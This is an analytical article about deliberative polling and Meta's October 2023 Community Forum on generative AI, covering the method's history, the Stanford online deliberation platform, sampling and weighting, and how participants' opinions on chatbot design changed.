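# Deliberative polling in Meta's Community Forums on AI

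## What deliberative polling is and how Meta came to use it

Deliberative polling is a method of measuring public opinion in which researchers survey a representative sample of a population, let those people read about an issue, discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, devised it in 1988. According to the lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions have held over 150 such polls, on subjects including Korean unification and the future of a football stadium in Poznań. Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, has used the method since 2022 to ask members of the public how its products should behave, and began asking about its AI systems in 2023. It calls these consultations Community Forums.

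### Raw and considered opinion

Fishkin began from disappointment with ordinary polls. George Gallup, who developed opinion polling in its modern form, expected it to give a whole nation something like a New England town meeting. In a 1939 lecture quoted by Fishkin and Luskin (2005), he said that newspapers and radio would carry the arguments to the public and polls would carry back the public's response. In *Considered Opinions*, their account of the first deliberative poll, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell think polls fell short of this hope because respondents know so little. In American surveys, roughly half the sample, depending on the issue, either admits not knowing where the two main parties stand or places the Republicans to the left of the Democrats. The political scientist Philip Converse had earlier compared people's answers to the same question two years apart. The answers looked much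 as if a small part of the sample held a fixed view and a far larger part answered at random. Converse called these random answers non-attitudes. Luskin and colleagues suspect that attitudes based on a little thought and information are more common than no attitudes at all.

Few people have reason to spend evenings studying pension policy, because one citizen's view changes so little. Social scientists call this "rational ignorance". Raw opinion is what people answer in an ordinary survey, often with little information or thought, while considered opinion is what they think after weighing information and arguments under good conditions. Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues (2022) treat this weighing as the root of deliberation in *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*.

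The difference may not matter in practice. Some researchers have argued that people use shortcuts, such as cues from a party they trust, to reach the preferences they would hold if they were well informed. Others make the weaker claim that individuals do go wrong but their errors cancel out across a population. If either group were right, a deliberative poll would produce much the same totals as an ordinary one, at many times the cost. Luskin and colleagues disagree with both, and part of the appeal of their method is that it tests the question.

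An ordinary poll estimates what a population thinks now, while a deliberative poll is meant to estimate what that population would think if its members had more information about the issue and gave it more thought. An ordinary poll can't measure this even with a larger sample, because the extra respondents would be no better informed. The result isn't a forecast either, since most of the public will never spend a weekend on the subject. As in any poll, generalizing from the sample to the population depends on random selection. Whether the participants' opinions become more considered depends on the "good conditions". *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes these as conditions in which a diverse group can discuss the arguments on both sides, gain knowledge and change their minds, without inequalities among them distorting the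 discussion.

Deliberation may leave people's opinions unchanged, but a second survey that matches the first is still a finding. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* quotes the argument that untested opinions carry a "deliberative discount", which should be removed if they survive a serious discussion unchanged.

### The in-person design

The organisers start by surveying a random sample, ideally before the respondents have any reason to read up on the subject. They then invite the respondents to an event some weeks later and send them briefing materials that set out the main proposals, with arguments for and against each. According to Fishkin (2018), an advisory committee whose members hold different views on the issue draws up the agenda and the materials. Some of the effect occurs before the event, because people who expect to discuss a subject in public start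 to follow the news about it and talk it over at home.

The event usually takes place over a weekend in one location. The organisers randomly assign participants to small groups, which had ten to twenty people in the early polls. They do this because most people discuss politics with others much like themselves. A trained moderator runs each group under rules that Gelauff and colleagues list. Moderators express no opinions, add no outside information and take no polls by show of hands. They do not correct false statements either. A moderator who corrects people soon becomes the authority in the room, and participants can consult the briefing materials and the experts instead. Each group also draws up questions, which a balanced panel of experts and sometimes politicians answers in a plenary session of all the groups. At the end, participants fill in the same questionnaire as at the start.

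Unlike jurors and members of many citizens' assemblies, participants in a deliberative poll are not asked to agree, because the organisers want to measure the spread of individual opinions after deliberation. A group that had to reach a common position would have reason to bargain and to pressure its dissenters, and the second survey would then reflect that pressure as well as the arguments. Even without having to agree, groups might converge, become more extreme, or follow their better-off members. *Deliberative Distortions*, an analysis of 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue in 21 deliberative polls, found that none of these effects was routine or strong, though groups had a slight tendency to converge. This is good evidence that the design works as a whole, but it does not show which of the rules are responsible.

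### Manchester, 1994

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people across Britain, a response rate of 74 per cent, and invited them to a weekend event, offering a hotel, £50 and the chance to appear on television. Of these, 301 came. Luskin and colleagues compared them with those who stayed away on 102 items and found the two groups similar on most, though those who came knew somewhat more about law and politics. Over the weekend, participants spent about five and a half hours in small groups, three hours with panels of experts and two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties.

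Opinion moved significantly on 35 of 52 questions. On a five-point scale, average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for a suspect's right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. But participants did not become more lenient on crime overall. Average support for the death penalty hardly moved, from 3.80 to 3.79, though this average hides many individual changes, since only 58 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent.

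Luskin and colleagues sorted most of the policy questions into five sets. On four of the sets, participants who got all seven factual questions right at the end had moved further in the general direction than those who got none right, by 7 to 10 per cent of the length of the scale. The starting opinions of a participant's discussion group had a smaller influence. This suggests that learning caused the change, but the quiz scores measure what people knew at the end, not what they had gained. Luskin and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a short quiz cannot register learning in people who begin near full marks. That is reasonable, but well-informed people may have shifted for some other reason. The Manchester poll also had no control group, so the weekend's effect cannot be cleanly separated from that of the news. The organisers of a 1996 American poll did interview comparison samples,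 and most of the significant changes survived the comparison.

### A public that nobody can observe

A deliberative poll estimates what people would think if they were informed. Nobody can check that estimate the way pollsters check an election forecast against the vote count, because the informed public it describes does not exist and never will. Being "informed" also has no single meaning until someone decides what people will read, whom they will hear and for how long, and a different booklet or panel might have produced a different hypothetical public.

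Luskin and colleagues reply with a more modest claim. They offer a window on "the comparative, not the superlative," meaning only that participants leave looking more like ideal citizens than when they came. On this view, the direction in which opinion moves may tell us more than where it ends up. They concede that even the direction could reverse if participants were still better informed.

Researchers can test parts of the smaller claim by checking whether participants learned, whether those who knew most changed their views most, and whether repeated polls give the same result. Evidence on repeatability comes from eight regional polls, most of them in Texas, in which electric utilities consulted the public about future energy needs. The samples, the groups and many of the experts differed from poll to poll, but the results broadly agreed. This answers the worry that one persuasive speaker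 swayed the participants. It does less to address the worry that the polls shared a bias, since all eight covered the same issues with almost identical questionnaires, and Fishkin has directed or advised every deliberative poll in the Stanford count.

Sturgis, Roberts and Allum make a related criticism in *A different take on the deliberative poll*. They argue that researchers have looked almost entirely at how deliberation changes the totals and have neglected other signs of quality in opinion, such as constraint, the degree to which one person's attitudes fit together. The criticism has some force because, if there is no real informed public to compare with, the evidence that an opinion is considered has to come from the answers themselves. A change in those answers is weak evidence on its own, since people can also change them at random. Luskin and colleagues' reply succeeds for the claim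 they actually make, but it means that "people moved towards this proposal as they learned more" is a safer reading of a deliberative poll than "71 per cent of an informed public wants it".

### How Meta came to the method

Before Meta used deliberative polls, it hired the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) in early 2022, a policy consultancy that had been urging technology companies to involve users in their decisions. From February to April, BIT ran three online citizens' assemblies with about 250 Facebook users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. They considered what Meta should do about posts on climate change that may mislead but contain no claim that a fact-checker could refute. After expert briefings and small-group discussions, participants voted on whether Meta should inform users, reduce the spread of such posts, prohibit them or do nothing. BIT reported that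 all three assemblies put informing users first and that participants generally disliked reducing the spread because they thought it stifled discussion. When Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* broke the story, Meta would not disclose what the assemblies had decided. BIT published the results later.

Those assemblies worked towards a joint recommendation. BIT named deliberative polls as another form worth trying, and Meta says it went further because it wanted to take the approach to more people. A poll suits that aim well because the organisers only have to add up questionnaires, rather than merge hundreds of discussions into one text.

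Two Meta executives explained the company's broader reasons. Harris (2022), in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, argued that giving more people a voice could improve the quality of Meta's rules. Harris, then the vice president in charge of governance, had also told Platformer that Meta did not believe it should make so many of these decisions on its own. Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, came closer to Fishkin's reasoning in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*. Clegg wrote that ordinary user surveys collect impressions from people who may not know the subject, whereas forum participants learn about it first. Meta also had more self-interested reasons to hold the forums. Watchdog groups were attacking its record on climate content at the time, and Platformer observed that trust in technology companies was at or near its lowest.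 Meta kept its full decision-making power. Harris described the forums' recommendations as non-binding, whereas Meta has promised to follow the rulings of its Oversight Board, which it founded in 2020 to review content decisions, unless the law forbids it.

The first forum to use deliberative polling was held in December 2022 and covered bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the shared virtual-reality spaces Meta was then building. BIT hosted it for Meta, and the Stanford lab directed the design. The central question was how far a platform owner should police "members-only" spaces, which people join by consent and where they may expect privacy. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*, the agenda held 56 proposals, each with background and arguments for and against, in text and on video. An advisory committee vetted the briefing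 materials and also supplied many of the experts for the plenary sessions. This overlap saves effort, but a blind spot in the committee could affect both the materials and the expert panels without anyone noticing.

The forums followed Fishkin's sequence online. Fourteen survey firms recruited social media users, who met by video in small groups moderated by Stanford's software and put questions to experts between discussions. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,342 participants who answered both surveys, in 32 countries and 19 languages (Stanford's announcement says 23). The surveys had 71 opinion questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with a "no opinion" option. Gelauff and colleagues report that the organisers assigned 7,863 people to at least one discussion room, so about a fifth of those assigned are missing from the comparison of the two surveys. Any difference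 between the people who stayed and those who dropped out would affect the results.

Unlike Manchester, the forum had a control group of 6,101 people who answered both surveys over the same period but received no materials and joined no discussion. Their answers show how much opinion shifts just from answering the same questions twice and living through the same weeks. Researchers can subtract that shift from the change among the participants, a calculation known as difference-in-differences.

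Participants' support for several protective measures rose, and Meta treated the exercise as proof that the method could work across the world. On the day in 2023 that Stanford published the results, Clegg announced another forum, on generative AI, which met that October. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) calls it the second forum, while BIT, which counts the climate pilots, calls it the third.

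## What participants read, discussed and asked in the October 2023 forum

Meta's forum on generative AI took place online on 28 and 29 October 2023. Adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, and each country deliberated separately in its own language. One of the two sessions covered how chatbots should give guidance and advice, and the other covered how they should interact with people and help people interact with each other. Democracy Technologies, a news site that covers digital tools for democracy, sent an observer, who reported that each session lasted about three hours. Both sessions began with small-group discussion and ended with a panel of six experts.

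### The briefing materials

Before the weekend, each participant filled in the first survey and received a 50-page information pack on the forum's purpose, the basics of how chatbots work and the discussion topics. BIT created the educational materials so that all participants would start from the same basic knowledge, since some already knew generative AI well and others did not.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) groups the 38 proposals on the agenda under twelve questions, ranging from which sources a chatbot should draw on to whether users may have romantic relationships with one. Each proposal came with background and arguments for and against it, and the organisers also showed these materials as videos during the event.

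Many of the proposals are nearly identical and differ in one condition. Three of them concern a user's past conversations. The first would let a chatbot use these to improve the user's experience even if the user doesn't know. The second allows this only if the user is informed, and the third adds that the user must be able to see and delete the chat history. Comparing a participant's ratings of all three shows how much each added safeguard matters to them. Another proposal would have chatbots draw on the views of the user's national organisations regardless of their human rights record, while a variant would make an exception for views that conflict with fundamental rights. The versions with the fewest safeguards are easy to reject, so the difference between the ratings of two versions is more informative than either rating alone.

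The balance of the arguments for and against is harder to judge, because BIT's account of the forum shows only two excerpts from the educational materials, and the appendices to the results report contain ratings but not the briefing text. Three months earlier, Connected by Data (2023), a group that campaigns on data governance, had raised the same problem about the metaverse forum. It noted that the materials did not appear to have been published and that there was little information on how the organisers had adapted them for different countries.

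An advisory committee vetted the materials and, as in the metaverse forum, supplied many of the experts for the panels. In describing the design, Chang and colleagues call the committee "distinguished" but do not name its members, so outsiders cannot judge whether they tended to overlook the same issues.

Participants' own arguments are easier to find. Democracy Technologies' observer watched a group discuss the proposal that informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. The first speaker had no objection as long as users were informed, and mentioned *Her*, a film in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another participant found the idea creepy but added that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution.

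BIT analysed a sample of the discussions and found that participants similarly weighed whose perspectives chatbots should reflect. Some wanted chatbots to use international sources for widely accepted matters, such as respect for human rights, and to add local views for nuance. Groups then struggled with what counts as "widely accepted" across cultures. Brazilian participants, unlike the others, insisted that local perspectives were critical. These examples show people reasoning about the proposals, but a sample chosen for a summary cannot show how common such reasoning was.

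### A room without a moderator

The groups met on Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, browser-based video software that does most of a moderator's work. Gelauff and colleagues describe the platform as of 2026 and list its main changes by date, so readers can work out most of what participants encountered in October 2023.

The platform assigns people to rooms as they arrive. Once enough people are waiting, it picks from them at random until one room reaches its ideal size, then fills the next. The developers first expected organisers to assign everyone in advance, but nobody could predict how many would turn up, so the rooms came out uneven. Assignment on arrival, introduced in March 2021, solves that problem but creates a smaller one, because latecomers tend to end up together in the last rooms. If people with poor connections or small children are more often late, those rooms will be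 less mixed than the others.

Groups had about ten members, but published counts of the rooms differ. Gelauff and colleagues report 166 rooms, as does *Navigating the Future of AI*, the announcement from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab. Another count is 792. The platform's records show 1,602 people assigned to rooms, which works out to about ten per room if there were 166 rooms but only two if there were 792, unless the higher count includes each group once for every time it met.

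After some instructions and a round of introductions, a recorded voice announces the first proposal, and the arguments for and against it appear beside the video. All microphones are off. A participant who wants to talk clicks a button and, if nobody else is speaking, gets 45 seconds with a countdown. Anyone who clicks during that time joins a queue that the whole room can see. An interrupt button for urgent matters opens the microphone for 15 seconds by default and pauses the speaker's clock. The person who interrupted must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again.

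When nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the software shows everyone a message encouraging them to speak. It also sends a nudge to anyone who has been silent for a set time, typically 180 seconds. Only the recipient sees an individual nudge, whereas a human moderator has to call on a quiet person in front of the group. The software picks the wording at random from up to 20 texts. Since May 2022, some of these have mentioned whichever of the listed arguments the group has discussed least. This steers the discussion a little, but only towards arguments already on the list, so no nudge would raise a good objection that the briefing materials left out.

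The order of the arguments may also have had some influence. The organisers fixed it in advance in October 2023, since the option to shuffle the arguments came only in May 2025. The first argument probably got more attention than it would have if the list had been shuffled.

Speaking turns were limited to 45 seconds to stop anyone dominating the discussion, but Democracy Technologies' observer saw many participants who didn't realise they could end a turn early, so their groups sat in silence until the time ran out. A human moderator would have stepped in. Some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing for as long as the observer watched, despite repeated nudges.

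Some participants must have missed a session or left early. According to the platform's records, a typical participant was scheduled to spend 3.8 hours in the rooms, but the 1,602 people assigned spent a total of 3,243 hours there, or about two hours each. Even if all of that time belonged to the 1,545 people in the final participant group, they averaged only 2.1 hours, little more than half of what the organisers had planned. These averages don't show how much individuals differed, but they do mean that "after deliberation" covers quite unequal amounts of deliberation.

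### Moving on, and dealing with abuse

Every room has to finish on time, because the plenary session comes next. The platform therefore sets aside 15 minutes at the end for writing questions and divides the rest among the proposals. It repeats the division at the start of each new one. If *R* is the discussion time left, *d* the length the organisers planned for the next proposal and *D* the total planned length of all the proposals still to come, the group gets

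*R* × *d* / *D*

minutes for the next one. Suppose a group has 40 minutes for four proposals of equal length. The first gets 10 minutes. If the group finishes it in 7, it has 33 minutes left and each of the other three gets 11.

Any participant can propose ending a discussion by clicking "Move On". The software then asks the others privately whether they are ready. The proposal passes if more than half of those who respond agree and at least two people vote for it. Because only responses count, two members of a group of ten can end the discussion if only one other person responds. This keeps inattentive members from blocking the rest, but it also lets an impatient minority cut a discussion short.

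The software prompts the group to consider moving on at 90 and 100 per cent of the allotted time. At 120 per cent, which would be 12 minutes for the first proposal in the example, it lets those already in the queue speak and then moves the group on, whether or not anyone has voted. The last proposal ends at 100 per cent. The software has forced these moves since April 2020.

To detect abuse, the software transcribes what people say, gives the transcript a toxicity score and checks it against a list of forbidden words in each language. Participants can also report someone as abusive or off-topic. The platform then polls everyone in the room except the person accused and the person who made the report, and passes the result to human supervisors, who can message the speaker, stop them from speaking for a while or block them. Reports of technical trouble go to the supervisors without a poll.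 The developers added automatic escalation for high toxicity scores in October 2023, but they give only the month, so it may not have been running on the weekend of the forum.

Staff can still supervise a room that has no moderator. They can enter unseen, read the transcript as it appears, nudge a particular person and, if things go badly wrong, move the whole group to another stage of the agenda. Because one supervisor can watch many rooms this way, the format costs much less than training a moderator for each.

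### Choosing questions for the experts

When the discussion ends, each participant can submit one question for the panel. The group ranks the questions by importance, then goes through them from the top so members can suggest changes to each author. About three minutes before the end, everyone ranks the questions again to choose the first one the group will send, then once more to choose the second.

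The platform combines these rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that scores each question by its place in every person's ranking. In its usual form, with three questions, a person's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. For example, if three people in a group of five rank the questions A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then B wins with seven points, ahead of A with six and C with two.

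| Question | From the three people | From the two people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Question B wins, although three of the five members put A first. A simple vote would have chosen A, which the other two liked least. The Borda count favours questions that nearly everyone finds worth asking, which suits a group that can ask only two. It can also pass over a question that matters a lot to some members and not at all to the rest. The last round of ranking lets participants avoid overlap by putting C ahead of A if A asks much the same thing as B.

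Slow typists were at a disadvantage in the October 2023 forum because the platform did not yet submit drafts automatically when time ran out. Since November 2023, it has done so for drafts that are long enough.

A country with 400 participants in groups of ten would produce about 80 questions a session, far more than six experts can answer in one sitting. Since April 2025 the platform has been able to group similar questions and use AI to draft a short list that represents them, but in October 2023 the organisers had to narrow the list some other way. Chang and colleagues write only that the experts answered questions "agreed on in the small groups". How the organisers narrowed the list deserves more detail, because whoever chooses the questions has a good deal of say over what participants learn.

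### Who corrects a false statement?

The platform follows the in-person rule that moderators do not correct errors. If someone claims that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database, the software does not check or correct the claim. It shows the vetted arguments for the proposal under discussion and leaves any correction to the group.

Moderating software that corrected participants could become the authority in the room, just as a human moderator could. Automated fact-checking also makes mistakes, and most of what people say about whether a chatbot should tell offensive jokes is opinion. But without fact-checking by the software, groups have to rely on the briefing materials, the experts and better-informed participants to correct factual errors.

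Meta lists correcting misinformation from the discussions among the expert panel's responsibilities, but it is not clear how the experts would hear about that misinformation. The panel answers questions, so a false claim normally reaches it only if someone doubts the claim, the group turns that doubt into one of its two questions, and that question is chosen in the final selection. The panel is least likely to hear about an error that everyone in the room believes. The arrangement probably works well for points that participants know they are unsure about, and poorly for confident mistakes about how chatbots work. If those mistakes go uncorrected, the second survey would record opinions based partly on them.

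### Automated and human moderation compared

Replacing trained moderators with software could change the results of a deliberative poll, and researchers have tested this in three countries.

The earliest evidence comes from an April 2020 poll on the future of solar power in Tokyo, which ran on the platform with 157 people assigned to rooms. In *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, Gelauff, Nikolenko, Sakshuwong and colleagues (2023) compared it with earlier in-person polls in Japan, one of them on a very similar topic, and found that participants rated the two formats about equally well. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Different people took part at different times, and those who accept an online invitation may expect less of an event than those who travel to one. The ratings also measure whether people liked the discussion, not whether it informed their opinions. In addition, the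 team, which included Fishkin, was assessing its own platform.

A randomised trial in Finland deals with most of these problems. Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned participants to in-person groups with a human moderator, ordinary video calls with a human moderator, or Stanford's platform with no human moderator. The comparison between the two online formats matters most for Meta's forums because it separates the effect of the software from the effect of meeting by video. According to Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. On the platform, 266 people in 28 rooms discussed drug policy and the taxation of fuel and motoring. They met in November 2023, a month after Meta's forum, so the software was almost the same.

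Gelauff and colleagues do not report the size of the differences between the formats. Members of a group also influence each other, so 28 rooms provide less independent information than 266 separate people would. A trial of this size can rule out a large effect of automated moderation but could easily miss a moderate one.

Mirko Reul and colleagues ran a similar trial in Nepal in May 2025, comparing in-person groups with groups on the platform. 268 people joined 40 rooms for a single 90-minute session on agricultural policy. They used audio only, and the final stage of the discussion differed from the usual one. Gelauff, a co-author of that study, and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal too.

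From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault stopped the platform's speaking nudges from appearing on participants' screens, even though the logs recorded them as shown. The Nepal trial is therefore less useful as a test of the full platform, because its groups deliberated without one of the main tools for drawing in quiet people. The fault also affected Meta's forums of November 2025, but not the one in October 2023.

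Together, the trials make it unlikely that automated moderation greatly distorted the changes of opinion in Meta's forum. They provide less evidence about the other benefits of meeting in person. Gelauff and colleagues concede that they have not managed to reproduce the coffee breaks and shared meals at which participants become friendly and come to understand each other. They also warn that online attendance is less reliable and that some people have no quiet place to take part. Meta says it helps participants who need equipment, internet access or childcare.

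### Who speaks

Critics of deliberation have long worried that men, the well-off and the well-educated will do most of the talking. A queue with a time limit should help, because nobody has to be loud or quick to get a turn. In the Tokyo poll, Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues found preliminary evidence that men and women shared speaking time more equally than in person, and that the platform did well across levels of income and education.

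But the limit applies only to each turn, so a participant can speak repeatedly if the queue is empty. In a deliberative poll of young Americans on the platform in May 2021, the 589 people who completed the first day spoke for an average of 208 seconds each. Although the software gives everyone an equal chance to speak, individual totals ranged from zero to 1,069 seconds, or almost 18 minutes.

In early tests, the developers tried a queue that gave some speakers priority, and it made participation slightly more equal. Participants preferred a queue whose order they could see and understand, and the developers chose that one. This was a sensible choice if the gain in equality was as small as they describe, since people who suspect the software of favouring others have less reason to trust the discussion.

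Whether the nudges help is unresolved. Since 2022 the software has skipped some of them at random so that researchers can compare what people do with and without one. Gelauff and colleagues describe this experiment but don't report a result. Some participants in the October 2023 forum ignored every nudge they received. They may still have listened closely, and if they filled in the second survey, their answers counted as much as those of people who had talked.

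## Who was sampled in October 2023 and what the surveys showed

YouGov, a polling company, recruited the 1,545 participants in four countries from its online panels, which people join by signing up to take surveys. How well the participants represent the public in those countries depends on this recruitment and on who dropped out. In each country, YouGov gave about 4,000 panel members the first survey and asked whether they wanted to take part in a series of online discussions. A third said they did. The organisers then randomly chose which of these volunteers to invite to the forum and which to place in a control group, who would answer the second survey without attending the forum.

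| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Final participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Share of invitees | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
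| Final controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Share of those assigned | 76.7% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

Meta chose the countries, and the organisers had planned for only 200 participants in each. Because YouGov recruited each sample separately, Chang and colleagues treat the forum as four independent deliberations.

Taking the controls from the same pool of volunteers was a good decision. If they had come from everyone YouGov interviewed, many would have had no wish to discuss chatbots and might have answered differently for that reason. But random assignment makes two groups alike only at the start, and about 61 per cent of invitees then dropped out, compared with 26 per cent of controls, who only had to fill in a questionnaire. The usual remedy is to compare all invitees, whether or not they attended, with all controls, but that isn't possible here because the organisers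 sent the second survey only to invitees who attended.

### What weighting can and cannot correct

YouGov weighted the answers, counting some people's more heavily than others' so that the sample matched the population on chosen traits. If women make up half of a country but only 40 per cent of a sample, each woman's answer counts as 1.25 answers and each man's as 0.83. In a process called raking, YouGov matched age and gender together, then education, and repeated the two steps until both fitted, since correcting one can make the other inaccurate. In the United States, the weights also accounted for race.

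Only 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants had no more than primary education. Elsewhere, Chang and colleagues put this group at 21.7 per cent of the Brazilian participants, apparently after weighting, so each of the 26 would have counted almost three times. In Spain the group had only four people, but Chang and colleagues still describe how its views differed from those of other Spaniards, by 30 to 40 percentage points on one proposal.

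They conclude that weighting makes the results "generalizable to the general population" of each country. That doesn't follow, because weighting corrects only for the traits it uses, and people who volunteer to spend a weekend talking about chatbots probably differ from the rest of the population in more than age, gender and education.

One such difference was experience with chatbots. Before the event, 59.5 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Three months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* put the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT at 18 per cent. The questions were worded slightly differently, but not enough to explain a gap of about 40 points. Pew's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* showed that the share had reached only 34 per cent by early 2025, and a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026)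 found 49 per cent of American adults using AI chatbots in February 2026. Chatbot use was therefore more common among the forum's American participants in 2023 than among American adults more than two years later.

The share of users in the American sample affects the results because users and non-users disagreed. Before deliberation, users were 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships. If the sample had contained 18 per cent users instead of 59.5, support for that proposal would have been roughly 8 to 12 points lower than the 37 per cent recorded. Users and non-users differed less in the other three countries, so the distortion there is probably smaller.

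Research on panels like YouGov's gives little reason to expect weighting to solve the problem. In a test with more than 30,000 interviews, Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* found that even the best procedure removed only about 30 per cent of the average error. The choice of traits to weight on mattered more than the choice of weighting method. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for samples of people who sign themselves up and 2.6 for panels recruited from random addresses. Pew withheld the names of the companies it compared, so YouGov's panels may do better or worse than the opt-in average.

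### What participants favoured

Support depended heavily on whether users would know what a chatbot was doing. The table shows the percentage in favour before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
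| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romantic relationships | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

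A condition about human rights made a similar difference to support. After deliberation, between 30 and 44 per cent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to draw on the views of a user's national organisations regardless of those organisations' human rights records. Support was between 61 and 70 per cent when the proposal excluded views that conflict with fundamental rights.

The countries disagreed more about personalisation. In Brazil, 65 per cent accepted chatbots using people's online activity to tailor answers, compared with 32 per cent in Germany. Support for humanlike chatbots rose from 38 to 54 per cent in Spain but declined in Germany.

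German support for letting informed users do as they like rose by 11.5 points, mainly among people who had not taken a side before. Opposition stayed at about 50 per cent, while the share answering "don't know" fell from 13.3 to 4.6 per cent and fewer people placed themselves in the middle.

### Subtracting the control group's change

The difference-in-differences calculation for each proposal is:

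(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

The subtraction assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. Two proposals, rated from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support), show how much it can affect the results.

| | Participants | Controls | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: as humanlike as possible, user not informed | 2.76 → 2.07 (−0.69) | 3.53 → 3.02 (−0.50) | −0.19 |
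| Brazil: use past conversations, user not informed | 5.08 → 4.02 (−1.06) | 5.75 → 5.85 (+0.09) | −1.15 |

The changes come from unrounded averages, so some differ by 0.01 from what the rounded ones give. In Germany, support for humanlike chatbots that don't tell people what they are fell clearly among participants, but it fell by most of that amount among the controls too, who had read and discussed nothing. The remaining difference of 0.19 is not statistically significant, meaning it could easily have arisen by chance. In Brazil, the controls' views hardly changed, so almost the whole fall among participants counts as an effect of the forum.

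Chang and colleagues publish this calculation for 36 opinion questions in each country. By a count of their table, 30 of the 144 results are significant at the 5 per cent level: 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. If the forum had changed nothing, about 7 would still be significant, because about one test in twenty reaches this level by chance. Four results are significant at the 0.1 per cent level, where chance alone would rarely produce even one. The forum therefore almost certainly changed some opinions, but several of the 30 results may be due to chance.

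American participants' ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 questions, but only 4 of these changes remain significant when the control group's change is subtracted. Some of the other 12 may be real. The control group was smaller than the participant group, and subtracting its change adds its random error, so differences of less than about half a point are often not statistically significant.

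Two changes in opinion appeared in Brazil, Spain and the United States, which makes them more trustworthy than changes found in only one sample. Support for using past conversations without telling users fell significantly relative to controls, while support for using them when users are informed and can delete them rose significantly. In Germany both changes went the same way but were too small to be statistically significant.

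In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions in the first survey, before anyone had received the briefing materials. Across the other three countries, they differed on 6 of 108, about what chance would produce. Chang and colleagues call the German differences small, and most were under one point. But on the question about letting informed users do as they like, participants started at 3.77 and controls at 4.83, a gap about twice as large as the change later attributed to the forum.

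Such gaps can create an apparent effect. If a group scores unusually low partly by chance, its next score will probably be higher, whatever happens in between. Five of Germany's eight significant results concern questions on which the groups already differed, and on all five the gap then shrank. The largest is a rise of 1.01, relative to controls, in support for chatbots relying mainly on national organisations for information. Participants' support rose by 0.48, while controls' fell by 0.53. More than half of the effect comes from people who did not attend, and without an explanation for that fall, it is hard to credit the forum with the full amount.

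A separate study suggests that the changes of opinion among the forum's American participants were more than noise. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models, for about ten minutes on average. Of the 65 proposals, 34 came from Meta's forum. On these, the average changes of opinion tended to match those of the forum's American participants. People who talked to the same models about travel showed no such pattern. Random changes in the forum would not have produced this match, so the most likely explanation is that both groups met similar arguments and responded in similar ways. The match also suggests that some of the change in the forum didn't require a weekend of deliberation or a group discussion.

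### What people learned, and opinions that stayed put

Both surveys included five factual questions about chatbots, and the briefing materials contained all the answers. The share answering correctly rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of question and country. The largest gains were on the question of what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to produce false information as if it were true). Correct answers to that question rose from 39.5 to 60.0 per cent in Germany, from 29.1 to 45.5 in Spain, from 34.0 to 49.6 in the United States and from 25.3 to 32.7 in Brazil.

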